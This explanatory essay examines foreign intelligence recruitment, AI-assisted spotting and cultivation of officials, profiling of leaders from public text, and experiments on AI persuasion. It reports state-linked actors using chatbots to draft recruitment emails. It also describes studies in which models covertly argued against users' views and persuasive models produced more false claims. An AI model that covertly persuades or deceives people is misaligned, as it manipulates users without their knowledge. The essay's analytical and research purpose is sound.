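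Günter Guillaume and his wife arrived in West Germany in 1956 posing as refugees, while working for the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. He rose through the Social Democratic Party, joined the chancellor's office in 1970 and became a personal aide to the chancellor, Willy Brandt. Police arrested him in April 1974, and Brandt resigned within two weeks. Guillaume had passed on documents and political gossip, but historians have not identified a policy that he talked Brandt into. East Germany already benefited from Brandt's policy of reconciliation with the East. Guillaume's greatest political effect came from his exposure, though Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, later wrote that it had never meant to bring Brandt down.

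The Stasi's bribes two years earlier had probably done more to change a decision. In April 1972 the opposition leader, Rainer Barzel, tried to replace Brandt through a parliamentary vote of no confidence. He needed 249 votes and got 247. Julius Steiner, a deputy from Barzel's own party, later admitted taking 50,000 marks to withhold his vote, and Wolf confirmed after reunification that the Stasi had paid Steiner. East German files implicate a second deputy, Leo Wagner. Steiner's vote alone would have left Barzel one short, but if both men would otherwise have voted for Barzel, the bribes kept Brandt in office.

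The case of Harry Dexter White, a senior US Treasury official and the main American designer of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is harder to interpret. Two former couriers for Soviet intelligence accused him of helping it. He denied this to a congressional committee in August 1948 and died three days later. Soviet cables that American codebreakers deciphered strengthened the accusation. Most historians now accept that he passed on information, but they disagree about what he thought he was doing. James Boughton, a historian of the IMF, has argued that White was talking to officials of a wartime ally, as his job required.

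The strongest claim about White's influence concerns Japan. Vitaly Pavlov, a Soviet intelligence officer, said in the 1990s that he had met White in 1941 and suggested ideas for American policy in Asia. That November, White wrote a memorandum that contributed to the terms the United States gave Japan shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor. But the State Department rewrote the terms and dropped most of the concessions White had proposed, and the Japanese fleet had sailed before Tokyo received them. White also had his own views on Asia. So even if Pavlov told the truth, his suggestions may have changed nothing. It is similarly hard to tell what effect lobbyists have when they help legislators who already agree with them.

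In January 2022 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned Parliament about Christine Lee, a London solicitor. It said she had knowingly carried out political interference for the United Front Work Department, the arm of the Chinese Communist Party that cultivates people outside the party. Lee had arranged donations to British politicians, including more than £400,000 to the office of one Labour MP, Barry Gardiner. Prosecutors never charged her, and a tribunal rejected her claim against MI5 in 2024. MI5 did not name any vote or policy that the money had changed. Such cultivation may be meant to influence decisions years later, or to produce goodwill rather than a particular decision, and either would be hard to detect.

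In November 2025, MI5 issued another alert, warning MPs, peers and their staff that Chinese intelligence was using recruiters' profiles on LinkedIn to contact people with access to Parliament. Two years earlier, MI5's head had said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Neither the alert nor the figure shows how many of those approached went on to help Chinese intelligence, or how many could affect a decision.

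The most specific allegations about decisions come from the American prosecution of Linda Sun. According to Newsday, Sun worked in New York's state government for roughly 15 years, at one point as deputy chief of staff to Governor Kathy Hochul, whose administration fired her in 2023. Prosecutors say she secretly worked for China in return for millions of dollars in kickbacks and bribes. They accuse her of keeping Taiwan's representatives away from the state's most senior officials, as Bloomberg Law's *Mistrial Declared for Ex-Hochul Aide Accused of Acting for China* (2025) reports. They also say she steered contracts for face masks and other protective equipment to a company connected to her husband, Chris Hu.

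Her lawyers replied that promoting good relations with Beijing was part of her job, and that the state was so desperate for masks in March 2020 that no one needed to pay a bribe. After a trial of nearly a month, the jury deliberated for five days but could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial on 22 December 2025. According to Newsday, he later set a retrial for 18 January 2027, while the two sides discussed a plea deal.

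If the allegations are true, Sun's position mattered mostly because it let her decide who met the governor. A governor does not set American policy on Taiwan, so the effect on China's larger aims would have been small. The jury's difficulty is understandable, because aides turn down meetings every day and a refusal made for Beijing looks the same as one made to save the governor's time.

### The objection that access changes little

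A sceptic could argue from these cases that recruited insiders rarely change policy. Guillaume reached the chancellor's office and supplied information. Lee's donations have no known result, and White might have made the same recommendations anyway. Sympathisers often already agree with the foreign service that recruits them, which makes them willing but means that recruiting them changes less of what they do. An agent who suddenly starts arguing for a foreign government's position also attracts suspicion, so the most valuable insiders have good reason not to.

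The public record understates success, though, because it consists mainly of people who were caught or accused, and would omit an adviser who tilted a decision and retired with honours. That possibility counts for little by itself, since the record would look the same whether there were many such advisers or none. But hidden influence is more plausible for some decisions than for others. Guillaume had years of access and no visible effect on policy, while two bribed deputies may have saved a government because the vote was close. Insiders can also block and delay more easily than they can create, and most of what prosecutors allege about Sun and Taiwan is that she prevented things from happening.

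The evidence suggests that recruiting an official reliably brings information and occasionally changes a decision, when the margin is thin or one person controls access. AI would lead to more changed decisions only if it made each attempt more likely to succeed or made many more attempts feasible.

### Spotting and assessing with AI

Recruiters were already using software for spotting before modern language models. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence, searched for targets on LinkedIn and checked the site's recommended contacts almost every day. He also advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and said he received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from American military and government staff with security clearances.

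Some people who appear to be recruiting officials have used language models for research. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in mainland China, whose users posed as staff of a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. They asked which American states had large concentrations of federal agencies and officials, and which online forums finance professionals used. They also asked about individuals, including the past interviews and interests of presenters at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. In one case they uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile so that the model could tailor an email.

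OpenAI considers recruitment a possible aim and does not say that a state ran the accounts. The model's answers came from public sources, so AI mostly saved time. Judging a candidate's character from such material is harder, and an officer who gets it wrong may approach someone who immediately reports it to the security service.

### Development, where the evidence is strongest

The Nimbus Hub users mainly wanted help writing emails to state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. Each draft offered paid consultation, praised the recipient's record in public service, stayed vague about the work, and tried to move the conversation to a video call. One user asked how to install software that swaps faces in live video, which would let an officer appear as someone else. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails and saw no sign that any target replied.

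Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported a similar network, also probably from China, whose front companies posed as European or Turkish. Its members translated offers to pay $2,000 an hour for interviews on American economic policy and to buy classified documents. They also polished letters to a US senator about a nominee for a government post. Of everything reported in the two cases, these letters come closest to an attempt to influence a particular decision, though OpenAI could not confirm that the senator received them. The network advertised machine learning that could identify influential people on social media, but the investigators found only nine accounts on X and one website. It seems to have received few replies.

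Criminals have gone further with automated cultivation. OpenAI also describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist held the first conversations. Human operators then took over with ChatGPT's help, and another persona pressed the victims for money. The scammers' messages suggest they handled hundreds of targets at a time. Lonely men who answer an advert are much easier to reach than officials with security training, and these victims were paying money rather than betraying an employer. Still, the case makes it plausible that an intelligence service could use AI to keep up friendly conversations with many junior officials and bring in a case officer only for the promising ones.

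A service can also steer people who never agree to help it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a research centre that Russian operatives appear to have controlled through an invented person. The operatives recruited staff in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These staff seem to have written much of the centre's published research. The operatives used ChatGPT to help run the campaign, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls Dark Clark, and to produce fake leaked documents. An official who met one of these researchers could not have exposed the Russians by checking the researcher's honesty, because the researcher would have been sincere.

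### Recruiting, handling and ending

There is much less evidence of AI use in the later steps. The 2025 network used AI to translate an offer to buy secrets, but persuading an official to accept such an offer is harder. The official has to believe that a real organisation will pay, keep quiet and help if something goes wrong. A model can write those promises, but a cautious target will want some proof that they will be kept.

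Recent court cases still involve people travelling and handling cash. The Justice Department announced one on 30 October in *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People’s Republic* (2026). The case involved attempts to recruit American military personnel and a $10,000 cash drop, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026). In November, a grand jury indicted a Chinese citizen accused of making repeated intelligence trips to the United States under the cover of a think tank, according to CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S* (2026). That charge remains unproven. Physical operations may be over-represented in court, because investigators can follow a courier more easily than a conversation on a foreign server.

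Former officers regard the personal bond as central to handling an agent. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* describes an American officer whose agent, living in a country that did not allow religion, confessed that he was devout. The two men prayed together, and this became part of their bond. An AI could imitate this kind of companionship in text, and some people form attachments to chatbots. But an agent who discovered that his friend was software might feel betrayed and know enough about the operation to do serious damage. Handlers also have to judge whether an agent is lying or has come under another service's control, and a wrong judgement can get people killed.

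AI could help a human handler with routine work, such as translating messages, recalling what a source said three years ago or noticing that two reports conflict. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a proposal from an American national security think tank, goes further, discussing models for persuasive dialogue, software that responds to emotion, digital personas and autonomous AI agents. The proposal shows what people close to the field consider worth building. AI might also make ending a relationship less necessary, because an invented online friend can stay in touch for decades, whereas a human officer who moves to another posting has to introduce a successor.

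Developers' reports show only part of this activity. OpenAI sees what people type into its own products, and a capable service has little reason to plan a delicate recruitment on an American company's servers. The same 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later updates suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort also used AI models running on the operators' own machines. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless or unskilled users, and those users' failure to get replies is weak evidence of what better-equipped services achieve.

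### What cheaper approaches would change

Suppose a service approaches 1,000 people, 2% reply, and one in ten of those eventually becomes an agent. It gains two agents. If AI lets it approach 20,000 people with the same success rate, it could gain 40. But if its case officers can safely handle only ten, it can choose the best ten and has little use for the other 30. The risk of exposure also grows. If 1% of the people approached report it, reports rise from 10 to 200, and one good report may be enough for a security service to expose the front company. AI makes a new front cheap to set up, though, so exposure would harm the service less than it once did.

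Mass outreach helps less with the most senior targets, because there are so few of them. A cabinet may have twenty or thirty members, and sending each of them a hundred invitations would only raise the alarm. Such outreach makes more sense against junior staff and outside analysts, the kind of people the Nimbus Hub emails addressed. Few of them can settle a decision today, but a service that could stay in friendly contact with thousands of junior officials would need only a few of them to be promoted. That can take a long time, as it did for Guillaume, who reached the chancellor's office 14 years after arriving in West Germany as a refugee.

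## Can a leader's psychology be read from public data?

Few outsiders get to know a head of government personally, but they can try profiling at a distance, which means judging a leader's personality and beliefs from speeches, writings and records. Governments have done this since at least the Second World War, at first with psychiatrists and later also with software that counts words. Language models can now read the same material in minutes, so it matters how much the material reveals about a leader.

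### From Hitler to Camp David

In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer to analyse Adolf Hitler. Langer's team read what they could find and interviewed people who had known Hitler, many of whom had become his enemies. Langer listed several ways in which Hitler's life might end and judged suicide the most plausible. Hitler killed himself in April 1945. But the study also explained Hitler through guesses about his childhood and sexual life that nobody could check.

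The psychiatrist Jerrold Post founded the CIA's Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior. A former colleague recalled for Brookings that Post often analysed leaders he had never met. His best-known subjects were President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel, whom Jimmy Carter invited to peace talks at Camp David in September 1978. In *Personality Profiles In Support Of The Camp David Summit* (1979), Post recalls Carter telling the CIA that he wanted to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat".

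Post's centre described Begin as increasingly rigid and inclined to oppose. Its paper "Sadat's Nobel Prize Complex" stressed Sadat's preoccupation with his place in history and the leverage this gave negotiators. Another paper compared how the two men thought, contrasting Sadat's hatred of detail with Begin's insistence on precise wording. The most practical advice came from an earlier study, which concluded that Sadat would make tactical concessions if persuaded that he would achieve his overall goals. Henry Kissinger had already used this approach as secretary of state, appealing to Sadat's long-range aims when talks stalled on technical points.

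Some of the evidence behind the profiles of Begin and Sadat was public. Begin had written two memoirs, and had described arguing with his Soviet jailers about details of Soviet law. The analysts also noticed that Sadat was saying "I" much more often in his statements. But Post found especially rich material in interviews with officials who had dealt with a leader in person, and outsiders could not read those interviews. The most famous case of profiling at a distance therefore relied partly on firsthand accounts.

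After 13 days with the two men, Carter said of the profiles, "I wouldn't change a word." Post, whose unit wrote the profiles, reports this praise, which Carter gave after a diplomatic success. Five days before the summit, however, Carter wrote in his diary that the briefing books, including the CIA's, "had set our expectations too low", according to a source note in the State Department's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*.

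An analyst may describe a leader well and still misjudge what he will agree to. A 1977 profile of Begin, reproduced in the CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013), reported that he opposed withdrawing from the West Bank but had left open minor concessions in the Sinai. He kept the West Bank, but in the 1979 peace treaty he agreed to give back all of the Sinai.

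### Scoring traits by counting words

Post's method relied on expert judgement, and two experts may disagree. The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed Leadership Trait Analysis, which instead relies on counting and scores a leader from 0 to 1 on each of seven traits. *Do Campaign Speeches Predict Foreign Policy?* (Özdamar, Halistoprak and Young, 2023) applied it to ten foreign policy speeches from Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and compared his scores with the average for 42 US presidents.

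| Trait | What raises the score | Trump in 2016 | Average president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in own ability to control events | Describing oneself or one's group as starting or planning actions | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Need for power | Describing oneself or one's group as trying to control or impress others | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Conceptual complexity | Words that suggest shades and alternatives | 0.60 | 0.59 |
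| Self-confidence | Saying "I" or "me" as the person who acts, decides or earns praise | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Distrust of others | Expressing doubt or suspicion about outsiders | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| In-group bias | Praising one's own group or stressing its strength | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Task orientation | Words about getting things done, rather than about people's feelings | 0.50 | 0.62 |

To score conceptual complexity, a coder counts expressions such as "possibility", "approximately" and "for example", which suggest that the speaker sees more than one side of things. The coder also counts expressions such as "absolutely", "certainly" and "irreversible", which suggest the opposite. The score is then:

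*conceptual complexity = high-complexity words ÷ (high-complexity words + low-complexity words)*

A leader who uses 30 words of the first kind and 20 of the second scores 0.60, the same as Trump. The formula counts no other words, so a speaker could raise the score by repeatedly adding "possibly" to a crude argument.

Hermann also interprets the traits in combination. She expects leaders who score higher on complexity than on self-confidence to be open to new information, and those with the reverse pattern to listen mainly for what supports their existing view. She recommends scoring interview answers because people choose their words less carefully when they speak spontaneously, and she advises using at least 50 answers of at least 100 words each.

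### Scoring beliefs by counting verbs

Operational code analysis measures what a leader believes about politics. Nathan Leites introduced it in the early 1950s to describe the outlook that members of the Soviet Politburo shared. In 1969 Alexander George turned it into ten questions about an individual (Schier and Marfleet 2006, *After the Midterm Ordeal*). One of these, P-1, is whether political life is essentially harmonious or hostile. Coders answer it from the transitive verbs (those that take an object) in a leader's speeches. They exclude the actions of the speaker's own side and classify everyone else's as positive or negative.

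*P-1 = positive share of others' actions − negative share of others' actions*

The result runs from −1, for a leader who sees only hostility, to +1, for one who sees only friendliness. Take this invented extract from a president's speech:

> Our allies supported us through the drought, and they saved the harvest. The northern bloc threatened our ports. It attacked our ships. Yet its doctors helped our wounded sailors. We will protect our coast.

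Other people perform five of the actions. Three are positive ("supported", "saved" and "helped") and two are negative ("threatened" and "attacked"). "Protect" doesn't count, because the president's own side does the protecting. P-1 is therefore 3/5 − 2/5, or 0.2. The average for US presidents is 0.39, so this speaker sees the world as somewhat more hostile than the average president does.

If a speechwriter had cut the mention of the doctors and written that the bloc "detained our wounded sailors", the score would have fallen to −0.2. In a collection of speeches with 500 such verbs, the same edit would move the score by only 0.004. The makers of scoring software therefore advise using at least 10,000 words.

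### What automation has changed

For decades, researchers coded speeches by hand, which was slow and not always consistent. A program called Profiler Plus now does the counting for both methods, using dictionaries and grammar rules. Özdamar and colleagues ran about 21,000 of Trump's words through it. Other researchers have built versions for languages including German, Turkish and Arabic.

A program always gives the same text the same score, but the score may still be wrong. A crude dictionary might count "they helped themselves to our oil" as a friendly act. Language models should make fewer such mistakes because they take account of the surrounding words. But a model may score "distrust" in its general sense rather than by Hermann's definition. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, noted that there was little evidence that models follow researchers' definitions faithfully. They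 worked with small models far behind today's, but anyone using a newer one would still need to check its scores against careful hand coding.

Researchers have begun to use language models to infer politicians' personalities. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a study in which Birkenmaier and Lechner looked for signs of agency (roughly, drive and assertiveness) and communion (warmth and cooperation) in the public communication of German-speaking politicians. They compared several kinds of software, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model prompted with a few examples, had the highest F1 score, which combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The score measures how well the model labelled text, so it can't show whether a politician who sounds warm is warm.

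The same limit applies to software that measures integrative complexity, or how far a speaker recognises several sides of a question and connects them. *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* reports that one such program distinguished classic works of philosophy from Trump's rhetoric more often than a rival system did. The program evidently detects differences in the prose, but a president who speaks simply at a rally may reason quite differently with advisers.

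In a 2024 study, Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 guess Facebook users' scores on five personality traits from their posts, then compared the guesses with an independent measure, questionnaires the users had filled in. The guesses had an average correlation of 0.29 with the questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the models would place a person in the correct half of the population on a given trait about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the errors were also independent across traits, the models would get all five right about 7% of the time, compared with 3% for coin tosses.

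Newer models may do better. Leaders also leave far more text than most Facebook users, though other people write much of it for them. The questionnaires were also imperfect, because people do not always describe themselves accurately.

Chief executives are in some ways easier to study than politicians, because many of them answer analysts' questions on a recorded earnings call every quarter. Their answers are less scripted than the opening remarks. In 2016 Ian Gow and three colleagues used language from such calls, along with separate personality data on some executives, to build a measure of the same five traits. The measure predicted the personalities of executives it had not been trained on, and was related to how their companies borrowed and invested. This does not show that personality drove the borrowing, since the chief executive of a company deep in debt has different things to talk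 about.

Two of the same researchers had earlier tried to detect deception on earnings calls, treating later corrections to a company's accounts as a sign that executives had misled investors. Their software beat random guessing by 6–16%. That might help an investor who follows hundreds of companies, but it is a weak basis for judging one executive.

### Chatbots that stand in for leaders

The CIA has taken automation further by building a chatbot that imitates foreign presidents and prime ministers, so that analysts can question them. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the agency developed it over two years. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply it was deployed. He gave no figure for how often the chatbot's answers match those the real leaders would give.

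An imitation also makes it harder to trace a claim to its source. The CIA had already built Osiris, a more conventional tool that summarises public and commercially available material for thousands of analysts. Discussing such tools with Fortune (2024), Mulchandani said that analysts needed to know "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". A summary can cite the article behind each sentence, but a virtual president's statement that he would never accept a ceasefire may come from a secret report, come from an old speech or be made up.

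The agency could test the chatbot by asking it questions before a press conference and comparing its answers with the leader's. It should also check whether the chatbot predicts better than a simple forecast that the leader will repeat what they said last time. Leaders usually do, so a chatbot could score well on routine questions without offering much insight. Analysts most need help when a leader breaks the pattern, as Sadat did in November 1977 by going to Jerusalem to address Israel's parliament. A chatbot trained on his earlier speeches would probably have given little warning of this.

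Outsiders can build a rough simulation of a minister by giving a commercial language model the minister's speeches and asking it to play the minister. A lobbyist or a spy could then rehearse an approach many times without alerting the minister. But they would be practising on the minister's public persona, and would not know how much the private person differed.

### Whose mind do the scores measure?

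Many leaders do not write their own speeches, and Özdamar and colleagues acknowledge that staff also rehearse or even pre-write most of their interviews. Schier and Marfleet reply that verb patterns are harder to fake than the surface message, because a speaker managing an audience pays less attention to them. That seems reasonable for an unscripted answer, but in a prepared speech a writer has chosen the verbs too. If a language model drafts the speech, software that analyzes it will partly measure the model's habits.

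The choice of speeches also affects the result. Özdamar and colleagues gave Trump a P-1 score of 0.14, far below the presidential average of 0.39. Another team got 0.26 from different speeches in the same campaign, about halving his gap from the average. Özdamar and colleagues find it reassuring that both scores put him in the same broad category. But when they scored only his passages on the Middle East, P-1 dropped to −0.01, so topic changed the score more than the choice of speeches did. A candidate attacking the government's record also has more reason than a sitting president to describe a hostile world.

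Scores also change with events. Schier and Marfleet compared the statements of George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton before and after their parties lost seats in midterm elections. Both presidents described a more hostile political world afterwards, and the changes were usually larger for Clinton, whose party had lost many more seats. Their beliefs may have changed, or they may just have had more opponents to talk about.

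*Individual Leaders and the State* (Walker, Schafer and Lambert, 2025) scored the statements of three Israeli prime ministers for each quarter. Personality seemed to matter more than events. P-1 was lower when the prime minister scored higher on distrust or self-confidence, but neither the number of terrorist attacks nor the number of deaths had a statistically significant effect on it. However, the trait scores came from the same statements as P-1, so a speech full of accusations would raise the distrust score and lower P-1 whatever the speaker privately thought.

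Walker and colleagues also ask whether a prime minister's public statements express personal beliefs or those of the governing coalition. If the statements come from a bargain among five parties, changing the prime minister's mind may not change the policy.

### From describing a leader to moving one

In 2023, Özdamar and colleagues argued that Trump's campaign speeches made it possible to predict his decision to withdraw troops from Syria, which he announced in December 2018. Their scores for his general outlook put him among the most conflict-minded presidents, which an analyst in 2016 might have taken as a sign that he would escalate. They instead emphasise his lower self-confidence when discussing the Islamic State group and his interest in quick returns. Their explanation may be right, but they already knew what he had decided. A fair test would require them to publish forecasts in advance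 and count the misses as well as the hits.

Looser predictions are even harder to test. Post recalls that a CIA study of René Barrientos, Bolivia's president, expected him to "burn himself out before his time" because he needed to prove himself as a man. Barrientos died soon afterwards when he flew his helicopter into a power line. Post tells the story partly as a joke, but a heart attack, a coup or a scandal would have fitted the forecast almost as well. Tsao (2021) reports in *Psychiatrists, Professors, Patriots* that doubts about the validity of such assessments persisted among intelligence officers and policymakers throughout Post's career.

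Post thought that most leadership decisions have several causes, and that personality matters most in unstructured negotiations between leaders from different cultures. If he is right, a profile should be more useful before a summit than before a vote that party discipline or a legal test largely decides.

A profile may also support contradictory conclusions. Trump scored higher on complexity than on self-confidence, which indicates openness to information under Hermann's rule. He also scored extremely high on distrust, which Özdamar and colleagues associate with leaders who do not take advice easily. Someone planning to influence him could conclude from the first result that they should send evidence, and from the second that he would suspect whoever sent it. Even an accurate trait score does not determine what to say, and whether messages tailored to personality persuade better is a separate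 question.

The last day of the Camp David talks shows how hard it is to tell what persuades a leader. A dispute over a letter about Jerusalem threatened to end them. By Carter's account, he brought Begin photographs that he had signed to each of Begin's grandchildren by name, and Begin was close to tears as he talked about them. Begin then accepted the letter. But Carter had also reworded it, so the photographs may have changed Begin's decision or only affected his mood. Carter did not need a personality score to learn that Begin loved his grandchildren.

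Sometimes leaders say what would change their minds. For example, Andrew Bailey published his reasons for a vote on interest rates, and readers could learn more about his next vote from those reasons than from an estimate of his conceptual complexity. Language models are well suited to finding such statements in years of speeches, minutes and interviews, and the user can check each one against the original.

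They also work much faster than Post's centre could. In April 1977 Carter read its study of Sadat on a Friday and asked for one by Monday of Shimon Peres, whom most people expected to become Israel's next prime minister. The centre had none ready, and its analysts were still on their first draft when Begin won the election. A language model could now summarise the public record of both candidates and their senior aides over a weekend. It could not supply the private recollections of people who had negotiated with them unless someone gave it those.

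## How well does AI persuade, and would it work on people in power?

A language model can collect everything a minister has said about a subject, but this helps an outsider only if a message can change the minister's mind. Over the past two years, researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people. Most were members of the public taking paid online surveys, so the experiments are better evidence of what the models can do than of how a minister would respond.

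### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the toughest test so far. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

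The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion, compared with the control group | Points by which AI beat them |
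|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching showed debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

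A shift of a few points on a scale may not change a yes-or-no vote, but many participants changed sides. Of those who began by opposing the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of people.

AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it went from beating the coached debating champions to matching them. A minister is unlikely to sit through 300 words in answer to every remark, so the result with shorter, slower replies may be a better guide to how well AI would persuade people in power.

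The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Fading is a serious problem for someone trying to win an election next year, but it hardly matters if the goal is to get a decision-maker to sign something the same day.

### Facts persuade better than profiles

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, and gave each model one of eight instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models that reframed the issue in terms of the participant's moral values were less persuasive than either.

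Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to the participant. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, trained the model on conversations that came with nine further facts about each participant, such as age and party, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one.

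In these experiments, knowing a person's politics and stated reasons added only half a point, so personality scores, such as an estimate of a leader's conceptual complexity, probably wouldn't make arguments much more persuasive. But the models had no information about whom the participants trusted, what they had promised or what they feared losing, which is what a lobbyist or case officer tries to find out. Nobody spent months preparing for a single participant, either. The experiments show that basic personalisation does little, but leave open how much a more intensive effort would add.

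Persuasive models were often inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out disagreeing. About 30% of the factual claims models made with this combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. The falsehoods may have been only a by-product of these methods, because telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

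However, people seldom notice false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could raise belief in the theory substantially, and could also lower it. A later correction reversed the rise, so the harm depends on whether someone provides a correction.

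### Getting people to act

An outsider who changes an official's opinion gains little unless the official acts on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that tested whether AI models could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI's persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

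The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be as high as 0.5, so this figure alone is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model mix all the techniques, including emotional appeals and requests for a specific plan, raised it by 23.7 points.

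The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did. This fits the subsidy account of lobbying, in which lobbyists help their allies do more instead of converting opponents. An AI might similarly prompt a legislator who already likes a bill to sponsor it, without changing any of their beliefs. But sponsoring a bill takes more time than signing a petition and uses up favours, so the effect may not carry over.

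### Outside the paid survey

To be persuaded, people have to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Paid surveys mainly test the second step, because participants have already agreed to read what the model writes. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

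Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

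This is the best evidence that a slanted chatbot would have little effect on most users. The two groups also differed in how much argument they got, so the evidence does not show that secrecy made the arguments weak. The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, while the open conversation was about nothing else. Most people probably rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy, but an aide in a finance ministry might do so ten times a day.

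A model may also need to be told to persuade before it has much effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for a side were persuasive, while the same models had no detectable effect when they only provided information. An AI adviser's accidental political lean may therefore matter less than its instructions.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, its effects should be visible in the real world by now, and finds no evidence of them. This argument is fair for election campaigns, which many people study closely, but weaker for private attempts to persuade officials, because the result of a successful attempt would look like an ordinary decision.

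### What researchers know about people in power

No one appears to have published a completed experiment on whether AI can persuade serving politicians or senior officials. *Decision-makers’ Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) is probably the closest. It included 1,345 civil servants and found no sign that they deferred too readily to an algorithm's advice. But the study predates modern chatbots, and its algorithm gave predictions without being able to respond to objections.

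*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a planned trial that would give Sri Lankan officials a language model to help them find and use evidence. The People Lab at Harvard is developing a similar tool, PolicyBot, and expected to start studies with policymakers in 2026. Both projects focus on helping officials use evidence rather than on persuading them.

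Small samples will make such trials hard to interpret. The Sri Lankan trial plans for 30 officials with the tool and 30 without, which is only enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.73 standard deviations or more, twice the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week experiment. Detecting an effect the size of that conversation's would take roughly 120 officials in each group, so no country could run such a trial on people as senior as finance ministers.

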